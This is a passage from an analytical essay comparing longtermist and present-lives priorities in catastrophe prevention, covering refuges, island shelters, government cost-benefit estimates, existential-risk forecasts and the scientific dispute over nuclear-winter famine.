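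These objections apply more strongly to promoting a particular moral outlook than to preventing mass death. Countries that cannot agree on an ideal society can still agree to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and doing so leaves later generations free to decide what they value. But someone who ranks catastrophes only by their effect on the far future still needs to know whether that effect is bad. If d were −1%, because a catastrophe would on average make the recovered future slightly better, the catastrophe in the table would have a weight of −0.8. With 10^16 future lives at stake, a 1% improvement would be worth 10^14 lives, which would outweigh even 7.2 billion deaths in the calculation.

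Evidence of lasting political damage is unlikely to satisfy critics who object that Bostrom's argument makes mass death a minor matter, because most of the reason to save a famine victim would still be what the famine might do to people who haven't been born. A famine that killed 100 million people but left every government and moral belief unchanged would have no effect on humanity's long-term trajectory, so it would again rank as the lowest priority.

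## Measures that prevent extinction without preventing mass death

Preventing a nuclear war saves lives and also removes whatever chance the war had of ending humanity. A bunker for 150 people might prevent extinction, but eight billion people would still die even if it worked perfectly. Nearly all its value therefore lies in the people who might descend from those inside.

The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, argued for saving a small remnant of humanity. He observed that someone who counts only deaths would hardly care whether a disaster killed 99% or 99.9% of people. (The difference today would be 72 million deaths, about as many as in the Second World War.) But the difference could matter enormously if it determined whether enough people survived to repopulate the Earth. Hanson set the minimum at 100 people living near each other,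 because groups of about seventy seem to have colonized Polynesia and the Americas.

Hanson then extrapolated from past wars. The chance of a war that kills more than s people is roughly proportional to s^−0.41, so rare, enormous wars account for most of the expected deaths. If people also differ greatly in their ability to survive, the chance that fewer than s people are left alive is proportional to s^0.41. Halving the number of survivors humanity needs would then cut the risk of extinction by about a quarter. Reducing that number from 1,000 to 10, perhaps with stored sperm, would divide the risk by about seven under this formula, although Hanson says fifty.

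Hanson called his analysis very crude and also applied it to earthquakes. Beckstead (2015) replied in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* that earthquakes cannot follow the pattern all the way up to global catastrophe, because rock breaks before an earthquake can get much stronger than magnitude 9.6.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a simple formula for their three layers of defence, which they call prevention, response and resilience. If c, g and e are the chances that a danger gets past each layer in turn, the chance of extinction is

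p = c × g × e

Halving any of the three factors halves p, so the paper advises funders to ask which factor they can halve the most times. Because the cheapest options run out, funders with a large budget should usually pay for work on all three.

The formula measures only the risk of extinction, so it leaves out a huge difference in lives saved. Suppose c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 1%, so that p is 0.02%. Suppose also that a catastrophe kills 10 million people if the response contains it and 4 billion if it becomes global without ending humanity. Expected deaths are then about 82 million.

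| Measure | Chance of extinction afterwards | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention: halve c | 0.01% | 41 million |
| Response: halve g | 0.01% | 40 million |
| Resilience: halve e, so that half of humanity survives instead of nobody | 0.01% | 400,000 |
| Resilience: halve e with a refuge for 150 people | 0.01% | 0.015 |

Some work on resilience would do much better than the third row suggests. For example, unlike a sealed refuge, a way to grow food without sunlight would also save people in many global catastrophes that humanity would survive anyway.

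### Sealed and underground refuges

In *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy*, Jebari (2014) proposed an underground refuge that would always be occupied. An empty bunker would offer little protection from a disease with a long incubation period, because people who fled there might already be infected. After a quarantine, about 150 people aged 18 to 40 would live in the refuge for about a year before others replaced them. A small nuclear reactor would power indoor farms, so the occupants could stay underground for decades if necessary.

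Jebari guessed the cost of the refuge by comparing it to an Ohio-class submarine, which has a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion. That is about $13 million per place. At GiveWell's estimate of $5,000 per life saved, $2 billion spent on bed nets would save 400,000 people.

Beckstead points out that building a refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the occupants survive it, and they can then help civilization recover in ways that people outside can't. Most dangers don't meet all three conditions. A hostile AI could probably find and kill the occupants, a hurricane would leave billions of other survivors, and a nearby supernova could damage the environment for longer than the refuge could last.

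Beckstead found only two dangers that might leave people in a refuge as the sole survivors: a plague engineered to kill everybody and a cobalt bomb (a nuclear weapon that would spread long-lasting radiation). He doubted that either would, since more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already live in isolation and American submarine crews can stay underwater for over 90 days. He thought a refuge might be more useful for keeping food, tools and skilled people together while other survivors struggled to organize.

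The possibility of mirror bacteria has since strengthened the case for sealed refuges. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems might fail to stop them. They could spread through soil and dust, so living on a remote island might not protect people.

*A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000*, a forum post from December 2024, describes a plastic tent that people could put up inside a garage or barn. Fans push air through several filters in a row and keep the pressure higher inside than outside, so that any leak blows outwards. Excluding labour, the materials, food and power for six people cost $46,400, or about $7,700 each. An earlier post, *Bioweapons shelter project launch*, had put the expected cost of a refuge at hundreds of millions of dollars.

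The tent would need very good filters, because its designer cautiously assumes that a single bacterium could kill everyone inside. Four people would use up to 100,000 cubic metres of air in a year. If each cubic metre contained ten million bacteria, as in the worst dust storms, the filters would have to stop 10^12 bacteria. To keep the chance of even one getting through to 1%, they could let in only one in 10^14. Filters for plutonium dust tested at Los Alamos let through one particle in 10^12 on average, which would mean about one bacterium a year. Adding more filters would probably solve this, but a commenter on *Last line of defense*, a later version of the proposal, objected that the main danger is to the food supply, which a shelter doesn't protect.

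Tents for all eight billion people would cost about $62 trillion. The designer hopes governments will prepare to make thousands of them, enough to preserve the species and some essential skills.

### Island refuges

An island can protect far more people than a bunker. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. It scored each in nine domains covering location, population, resources and society. Australia came first with 0.71 out of 1, followed by New Zealand with 0.68 and Iceland with 0.64, according to ScienceAlert.

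Their follow-up, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, used 14 indices and data from the early months of COVID-19. The same three countries led, with scores of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58, and Newswise reports that Japan and Cuba were also in the top five. The scores are averages of indicators such as education and health security, so 0.71 doesn't mean a 71% chance of survival.

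The three leading countries have about 33 million people, only 0.4% of humanity but enough to keep some industry and universities going, which 150 people could not do. Closing the borders would also save islanders' lives. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reports that islands had 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people during COVID-19, compared with 194 elsewhere.

Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on resilience to global catastrophes and concluded that no country is safe from all of them, though Australia did best overall. But the isolation that keeps out a plague also makes it harder to get fuel, medicine and fertilizer, and Australia's alliance with the United States could make it a target in a nuclear war. New Zealand is a less likely target, but *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* cites estimates that a nuclear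 winter would cut its crop yields by 8% to 61%.

An island also has to close its borders in time. In *Biodefense Shelters*, Vaniver gives the example of the Pitcairn Islands, where a ship arrives about once a year. If the world took six months to notice a deadly plague, the islanders would have roughly an even chance of hearing about it before the next ship landed. New Zealand has many more visitors, so it would have to detect the disease much sooner. Boyd and Wilson list the speed of border closure as an open question, and ask whether a smaller island such as Tasmania might make a better refuge.

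### Settlements off Earth

A settlement on the Moon or Mars could survive a disaster that reached every place on Earth, such as a deadly toxin spread through the whole atmosphere. It would save only the settlers, and only if they no longer needed supplies from Earth.

Jebari started from a 2009 estimate for a four-person Moon base of $35 billion, plus about $7 billion a year. He scaled this up to 80 people and got roughly $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year, but thought the true cost might be two or three times higher. The industry needed to make the colony self-sufficient would add to that. Rockets have become much cheaper since 2009, but Jebari also raised a medical problem: nobody knows whether women could have healthy babies in low gravity. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* suggests sharing the expense with scientific or commercial missions. That would make a base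 cheaper, but the base wouldn't be a refuge while it still depended on Earth for spare parts.

### Seeds and knowledge

A seed bank can help farmers alive now as well as their descendants. If smoke or volcanic dust blocked the sun, many countries would have no crop varieties suited to the cold, and a seed bank could supply some. But farmers would first have to reach it and then grow enough seed to plant whole fields. Jehn and colleagues include the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the Norwegian Arctic, among facilities that the countries relying on them might struggle to restore after a disaster.

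Storing books and machines is more controversial. Hanson thought they would be nearly useless to 100 survivors, who couldn't run an industrial society or perhaps even a farming one. He suggested filling refuges with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. Their descendants might take up to 20,000 years to regain today's population and productivity, but he thought it mattered little on a cosmic scale whether recovery took 1,000 years or 100,000. Jebari wanted to store manuals, solar panels and manufacturing equipment, because people have already used much of the easily extracted coal and oil.

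Hanson's view depends on how likely humanity is to die out before it recovers. If natural disasters have a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity each year, the risk of extinction is 11% during a recovery that takes 100,000 years and 0.1% during one that takes 1,000. At one in 14,000 a year, the upper limit in the studies of recovery, humanity would almost certainly die out during the longer recovery and would have a 7% chance of dying out during the shorter one. An archive that did save that much time could therefore be very valuable, even though it would save nobody during the catastrophe itself.

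### One budget, two uses

Suppose a catastrophe is certain to happen. It has a 99% chance of killing four billion people and a 1% chance of killing everyone. A government can afford one of two measures:

- A refuge for 150 people, which halves the chance of extinction to 0.5%.
- Mass protection, which halves the deaths in the survivable case to two billion but leaves the chance of extinction at 1%.

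Let F be the number of future lives at stake, q the chance that the people in the refuge could rebuild civilization, and d the increase in ordinary survivors' chance of rebuilding because more of them are alive. If future lives count as much as present ones, the expected gains in lives are roughly

refuge: 0.005 × q × F

mass protection: 1.98 billion + 0.99 × d × F

| Future lives (F) | q | d | Gain from refuge | Gain from mass protection |
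|---|---|---|---|---|
| None counted | – | – | Less than 1 | 2 billion |
| 40 billion | 100% | 0 | 200 million | 2 billion |
| 8 trillion | 100% | 0 | 40 billion | 2 billion |
| 8 trillion | 50% | 1 percentage point | 20 billion | 81 billion |
| 10^16 | 50% | 1 percentage point | 25 trillion | 99 trillion |

If mass protection has no effect on recovery and the refuge's occupants are sure to rebuild, the refuge is the better choice when more than about 400 billion future lives are at stake. If each future life counts for a tenth of a present one, the threshold rises to four trillion.

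But if halving the deaths improves the odds of recovery by more than about half a percentage point, mass protection is better than the refuge however large the future is, because both gains scale with the size of the future. Pessimism about recovery weakens the case for the refuge, both because 150 people would be less likely to rebuild and because mass protection would have more room to improve everyone else's chances.

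People who give little weight to future lives have almost no reason to pay for a refuge. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* therefore calls refuges "pure longtermist goods" and argues that governments should fund them when citizens are willing to pay.

### Objections to refuges

Any refuge needs a way to decide who gets a place. Governments built many bunkers for their own officials, and the American bunker Mount Weather was at first for men only, which would have made repopulation difficult. The private company Vivos received about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places. Jebari proposed a random draft, like jury service, with some compensation for lost income. A draft is fairer than selling places, but this one would still exclude people over 40 and anyone who needed specialist medical care.

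Choosing a refuge's occupants by lottery doesn't make it easier to keep everyone else out. Jebari wanted the location to be a state secret and the occupants to be able to seal themselves in, perhaps opening the door only after a majority vote. In a plague, letting in an infected relative could kill everyone inside without saving the relative, but in a famine, the people outside might just need the food. Island refuges need no lottery, but nobody has asked the residents whether they want their island to serve as one, and Boyd and Wilson say researchers should find out.

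Few people seem to want to live in a refuge. At a 2022 workshop on shelters, Vaniver asked about 25 people with a professional interest in the subject whether they would move into one, and nobody raised a hand. Vaniver preferred the idea of a self-sufficient island farm run by young people doing national service.

Leaders who feel protected may also try less hard to prevent disasters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave interactions between their layers out of the model, but the earlier example shows how much these could matter. A refuge that halves e lowers the risk of extinction unless it also makes a catastrophe twice as likely. But if it made a catastrophe even 1% more likely (10.1% instead of 10%), expected deaths would rise by about 800,000. A random draft would partly address this, because leaders without a reserved place have as much reason as before to prevent the disaster. The tent's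 designer says in *Last Line of Defense* that most effort should go into preventing mirror bacteria from ever existing.

The objection that humanity would probably survive without refuges is stronger, and Rodriguez's estimates support it. Vaniver adds that the first isolated community is worth far more than the next, and that several already exist. Jebari answers that the worst danger may be one nobody has foreseen. Beckstead expected unforeseen dangers to resemble the known ones, most of which are either too destructive for a refuge to survive or not destructive enough to make one necessary. Mirror bacteria, which were not on his list, may be an exception. The case for sealed shelters therefore now depends largely on how likely mirror bacteria are and whether the people inside could keep growing food.

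### Measures that save millions but hardly affect extinction

Unlike Jebari's refuge, Switzerland's nuclear shelters could save millions of people from blast and fallout in a nuclear war but would do little to prevent extinction. They have room for the whole population and hold about four and a half months of food. But a war that left anyone alive in Switzerland would almost certainly leave people alive elsewhere too, so someone who cared only about extinction would see little reason to build them.

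Some measures serve both aims. *The four pillars*, a biodefence plan from 2025, proposes stockpiling reusable respirators that filter out at least 99% of particles, keeping germs out of ordinary buildings, and detecting new diseases early. It estimates that these three measures could achieve widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. The respirators might not protect people well enough against mirror bacteria, which could come from the environment as well as from other people. But in a plague that spreads between people, they could keep power stations, waterworks and hospitals running, which would save lives and make collapse less likely. At $50 each, 40 million respirators would cost $2 billion, the same as Jebari's refuge for 150 people.

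## What the lives of people now alive justify

People who care only about those alive today have good reason to buy respirators, and similar reasoning may justify spending far more to prevent the worst disasters. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that questions about future generations seldom affect what anyone should do, because the pandemics and wars that longtermists work to prevent might come within 10 to 30 years and kill "you and everyone you know". He thought this argument would persuade more people than asking them to care about their descendants in the year 30,000.

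To make the two views disagree, Alexander had to imagine a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only present people, while a longtermist would strongly prefer the chance to prevent the war. He doubted that such choices come up in real life, because nobody can end poverty for a billion people with certainty.

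### Counting only the living

With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points (one in 10,000) saves

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 expected lives

At $5,000 per life, saving that many people with bed nets would cost $4 billion. A programme that achieved the cut for less would be a better use of money than bed nets, even if future people counted for nothing.

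A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would kill 800 million people, so reducing its probability by 0.01 percentage points would save 80,000 lives in expectation. If only people now alive count, extinction is only ten times as bad. The smaller disaster then deserves equal priority if it is ten times as likely and a given sum of money reduces both risks by the same proportion. For someone who also counts 10^16 future lives and thinks the smaller disaster would do no lasting harm, that disaster would have to be more than 12 million times as likely as extinction to deserve equal priority.

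In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated the chances of such disasters. Rose Hadshar reports the median answers from the superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The last two columns of the table convert these chances into expected deaths, assuming that every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of eight billion people.

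| Danger, by 2100 | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths from extinction | Expected deaths from other catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 30 million | 14 million |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 6 million | 31 million |
| Engineered diseases | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.8 million | 6 million |
| Natural diseases | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.1 million | 8 million |

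AI is about five times as dangerous as nuclear weapons when judged by the chance of extinction, but the two are close in expected deaths, at 44 million and 37 million. Natural diseases also rank above engineered ones by expected deaths. The 10% death toll for a catastrophe is a minimum, so nuclear war could easily come first if it killed more. Rodriguez has estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people on average.

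### What a government would pay

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the kind of cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, a far higher bar than 10% of humanity. For the next 100 years they use Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

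1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

or about 1.85% per decade. Since each catastrophe would kill at least five out of every nine people, the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Agencies price such risks by what people will pay to reduce them. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's figures for 2021 ran from about $7 million to $16.5 million, with $11.8 million as the main estimate.

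Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that searches wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. For 330 million Americans, that means saving 181,500 lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Even if all the costs come at the start and all the benefits come ten years later, the benefits are worth $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year. About 80% of that would go to Americans already alive. With the assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

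Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a much larger figure for AI alone. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year of GDP per person. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the risk and how well money could reduce it. The simulations gave no weight to future generations, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. But in a third of them it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was too low or the spending too ineffective.

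One percent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year, whereas Shulman and Thornley's package includes at most $10 billion for AI over a decade. They priced particular projects, while Jones assumed that safety always rises smoothly with spending. A calculation based on the value of present lives can therefore justify a very large budget without identifying how to spend it.

### What a donor would pay

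A project can be good value for the American government and still be a poor choice for a donor who could save a life for $5,000. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis (2018) made one of the first estimates of the cost of saving a year of life by reducing extinction risk, for people who give no weight to creating happy lives. If all 7.6 billion people then alive had died at once, they would have lost an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and a programme that spends $1 billion a year to lower each year's risk by a hundredth of its level. These numbers give about $4,000 per year of life saved. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Lewis got a mean of $9,200 and a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

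At $9,200 per year, saving 32.5 years costs about $300,000. That is less than a twentieth of the lowest American value of a statistical life, but 60 times the cost of saving someone with bed nets. Lewis concluded that, on a person-affecting view, reducing existential risk is a good buy but probably not the best one. A commenter replied that the same work would also prevent smaller catastrophes, and that preventing these might add more value than preventing extinction because they are so much more likely.

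Shulman and Thornley's package is more cost-effective when foreign lives are counted. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least five million expected lives worldwide, at $80,000 each, and cutting it by 0.5 points would lower the cost to $16,000 each. A donor would still save more lives per dollar with bed nets, although the best projects in the package should cost less per life saved than the average.

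Eli Lifland (2022) tested Alexander's argument in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*. Lifland roughly estimated that saving a present life costs $375 through work on AI, $1,000 through work on pandemics, $1,250 through work on nuclear war and $4,500 through global health, and that animal welfare work achieves the equivalent of saving a human life for $450. Lifland thought the figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and concluded that strongly prioritizing existential risk may depend on caring about future people.

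The pandemic figure shows how fragile these estimates are. Lifland started from a published estimate that $250 billion would reduce biological risk by 1%, or about $104,000 per life. Lifland then divided this by roughly 100 because the estimate was conservative and the work would also prevent lesser pandemics. For nuclear war, Lifland divided the $250 billion by only ten. If a 1% reduction instead cost the same for both dangers, preventing nuclear war would cost about one-eighth as much per life, because Lifland assumed a 40% chance of a war that kills five billion people and only a 3% chance of an existential pandemic.

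Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, added that the first billion dollars probably achieves 10 to 100 times as much as the same amount given after tens of billions have been spent. That would raise Lifland's AI figure to between $3,750 and $37,500 per life. So the case based on present lives is stronger for governments that have hardly started on a problem than for donors who join late.

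### Do the two standards recommend the same things?

Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy, which they define as one that treats the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. If they are right, governments can protect the far future mainly by protecting their own citizens, which bears on the charge that longtermism neglects mass death.

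One reason is that many of the best ways to reduce existential risk also save the lives of people now alive cheaply. The other is that each measure reduces the amount of risk the next one can remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. If safer research halves the first chance, the total risk falls by half a percentage point. If early detection then halves the second chance, the total risk falls by only another quarter of a point.

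| Decision | Value to people now alive | Strong longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and contain pandemics | Worth paying for | Worth paying for |
| Prevent nuclear war | High priority | Worth paying for, but lower priority than AI and engineered pandemics |
| Build refuges | Almost no value | High priority |
| Cut extinction risk by 10^-8 | Worth up to $23 million to Americans, at $7 million per life | Worth 100 million lives, if 10^16 lie ahead |
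| Keep spending after costs exceed benefits to the living | No | Yes |

Ord's estimates explain the second row. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. A strong longtermist with a fixed budget would therefore probably move money from nuclear war to AI and pandemics. Shulman and Thornley add that the indirect harm a nuclear war could do to later generations would narrow the gap.

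The remaining differences are small as a share of the total reduction in risk, but they can be large in expected lives. Suppose cost-benefit spending cuts existential risk by 1 percentage point, and further longtermist spending cuts it by another 0.01 points. The cost-benefit spending then achieves 99% of the reduction. But if 10^16 lives lie ahead, the last 0.01 points are worth a trillion expected lives, which a longtermist who takes that figure literally can hardly ignore.

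Shulman and Thornley think voters would throw out a government that went much further, since it would have to raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and perhaps hold back useful technologies. Cost-benefit analysis rarely requires people to pay much more than the benefit is worth to them, and American agencies already use it. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to accept this limit in private as well as in public, partly out of respect for their fellow citizens. Longtermists could still try to persuade people to pay for refuges. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

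This is a good argument for how longtermists should behave in a democracy, but it doesn't show that the two moral views agree. The main cost-benefit calculation leaves out more than 4.8 million of the five million expected lives that a 0.1-point cut in risk would save, because those people aren't American. Cost-benefit analysis also gives a lower value to lives in poorer countries, because people there can pay less to avoid danger. Critics who object that longtermism neglects the global poor may not find this standard much better.

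MacAskill replied to Alexander that any agreement between the two standards is "very fragile" and could disappear as more money arrives or the evidence changes. He also worried that people recruited through concern for their own safety might decide that the benefits of advanced AI were worth the risk. *The Paradox of Doom* explains that a purely selfish person has no reason to treat human extinction differently from their own death, and everyone alive today will probably die within a century anyway.

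Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how far this reasoning can go. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend that to 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching increases the average life expectancy of people now alive as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

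where x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately. The limit is about 97%. If the gain is only 20 years, it falls to 33%. Bostrom goes on to consider waiting for safer technology, which often makes a delay worthwhile, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. For someone who expects 10^16 future lives, a 97% chance of losing them would be an appalling price for longer lives today. Here the person-affecting standard can favour *more* extinction risk.

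### How reliable are the probabilities?

Shulman and Thornley's 17% mixes two kinds of estimate. Ord's figures for AI and pandemics are for existential catastrophes, which people might survive, but the calculation treats each catastrophe as killing at least five billion people. An AI takeover that killed nobody would count towards Ord's 10% for AI, but preventing it would save no lives. The calculation also leaves out pandemics that kill billions without being existential, so the 17% could be too high or too low.

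Forecasters also disagree widely. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster. For engineered diseases, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction was about 300 times lower than Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe, and the difference in definitions doesn't easily explain so large a gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, so there is little reason to prefer either group based on their record. AI has also advanced a great deal since they made their forecasts.

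These disagreements can change the result. If the risk of a global catastrophe is a tenth of Shulman and Thornley's figure, and their package removes the same share of it, the conservative estimate of its benefits falls from $646 billion to about $65 billion, far below the cost. The size of that share is also a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many versions of the world that fit the evidence, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

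Their case for the pandemic measures doesn't depend on any of these forecasts. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, and by one estimate, COVID cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, reducing the annual chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than all the pandemic measures in the package would cost. The most secure argument for preparing against a plague that could kill everyone is therefore based on one that killed about 0.1% of humanity.

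## Nuclear war, climate change and food supply

Preparing for a pandemic makes sense whether or not future generations count. Nuclear war, climate change and failures of the world's food supply are harder cases, because they could kill tens of millions of people, or billions, but few analysts expect any of them to kill everybody. If ranking disasters by extinction risk has drawn attention away from mass death, the effect should be easiest to find in these three areas.

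### Where the rankings put them

The best-known estimates of existential risk come from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). *Extinction risks and resilience* (Kattan, 2022) reprints them. Each estimate is the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI with the wrong goals | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other harm to the environment | 1 in 1,000 each |
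| Natural pandemics and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 each |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |

By these figures, AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war or climate change. Famine has no figure of its own because it is one of the ways a war, a volcano or an asteroid would kill people. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that Ord meant the numbers only to "show the right order of magnitude".

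Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, though he gave no new figures for either. Emissions were no longer following the worst pathway, which many of the direst predictions had assumed. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, had also narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He attributed the rise in nuclear risk to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, and a collapse in funding for arms control.

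The careers charity 80,000 Hours influences what people do more directly, because it ranks problems for its readers to work on. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd recalls that it began with global health and later recommended work on pandemics and AI. AI reached the top of its ranking in 2016. The charity then rated work on AI as over a thousand times more promising than work on health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations*.

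In October 2024, the charity 80,000 Hours removed climate change from its top problems and placed it beside global health (*Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*, 2024). In June 2025, it stopped listing nuclear weapons separately and included them under conflict between great powers (*Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems*, 2025). Its current list begins with AI that escapes human control, people using AI to seize power, and pandemics. Great power war comes below a group of newer concerns, most of them about AI, and climate change comes last.

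### How many people a nuclear winter could starve

Kattan takes his figures for famine from Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), who linked climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country would have after a nuclear war. They tested six amounts of soot that burning cities might send into the upper atmosphere. Five represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the sixth a war between Russia and the United States with its allies.

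| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The three wars with 250 warheads differ in the power of the bombs. In every war, famine threatens at least nine times as many people as the explosions kill. In the worst one, calorie production from the main crops falls by about 90% in the third and fourth years, and 80% of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied are left without food.

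These totals depend heavily on what people do with the food that remains. The table assumes that countries stop trading food, that people eat half of the grain that would have gone to animals, and that each country shares its supplies so as to keep as many people alive as possible. The assumption about trade is pessimistic, but the one about sharing is optimistic. Under these assumptions, a war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot could starve 2.5 billion people. In the models, the same war would in principle leave enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops that now feed livestock, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across the world.

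The models also leave out fallout, wrecked ports and broken power grids. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, argues that even a "limited" exchange could raise food prices sharply and disrupt water and power far from any explosion. Many people could therefore die of hunger even if the cooling were mild.

### The dispute over soot

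Researchers disagree fiercely about how mild the cooling might be. 80,000 Hours' main article on the subject, *Nuclear weapons*, describes a list of nine published papers that estimate it. Alan Robock or Brian Toon, who both worked on the Xia study, co-wrote six of them. For a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 small warheads, their models give a drop of 1 to 2°C lasting three to ten years. Reisner and colleagues, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, modelled the same war and found a drop of 0 to 0.5°C, mostly near the poles.

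The two groups disagree about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise. Rain removes smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years.

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) traces the split to the 1980s. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the American weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. The weapons laboratories have an interest in the answer, because severe cooling would make a nuclear first strike suicidal even if the enemy never fired back. Those who predict severe cooling have interests too. Robock and Toon openly want fear of nuclear winter to deter war, and a Swedish anti-nuclear group funded a third team that broadly agreed with them. A model's funding may explain some of its assumptions, but it can't establish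 how high smoke from a burning city would rise.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by the US Congress, contains no modelling of its own and no estimate of deaths. It sets out four scenarios for future studies to model, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It finds especially large uncertainties in the fires and their smoke, and in how ecosystems and people would respond.

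The review gives some reason to doubt the highest death toll. In Xia and colleagues' largest war scenario, 4,400 warheads hit cities, more than twice as many as the review's largest scenario uses in total. The committee also thought that countries would be more likely to use about half their weapons than all of them, and it wanted future studies to include targets outside cities. But if the soot rises as Xia and colleagues expect, even 500 warheads on cities are enough to leave 2.5 billion people without food.

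The next major assessment will come from a 21-member scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in December 2024 to study the effects of nuclear war. Ross expects its report in 2027, which would be the first UN study of the question since 1988. Meanwhile, Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists, has published papers from a workshop it helped to hold in Stockholm in June 2026 as *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

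Toon lectured on the state of the evidence at Stanford University in October 2026. The announcement, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), notes that estimates of deaths range from zero to the entire population of the Earth. Deaths from explosions are fairly easy to calculate, but deaths from a collapse of farming, which could be ten times as high, are much harder to predict.

### Why most analysts expect survivors

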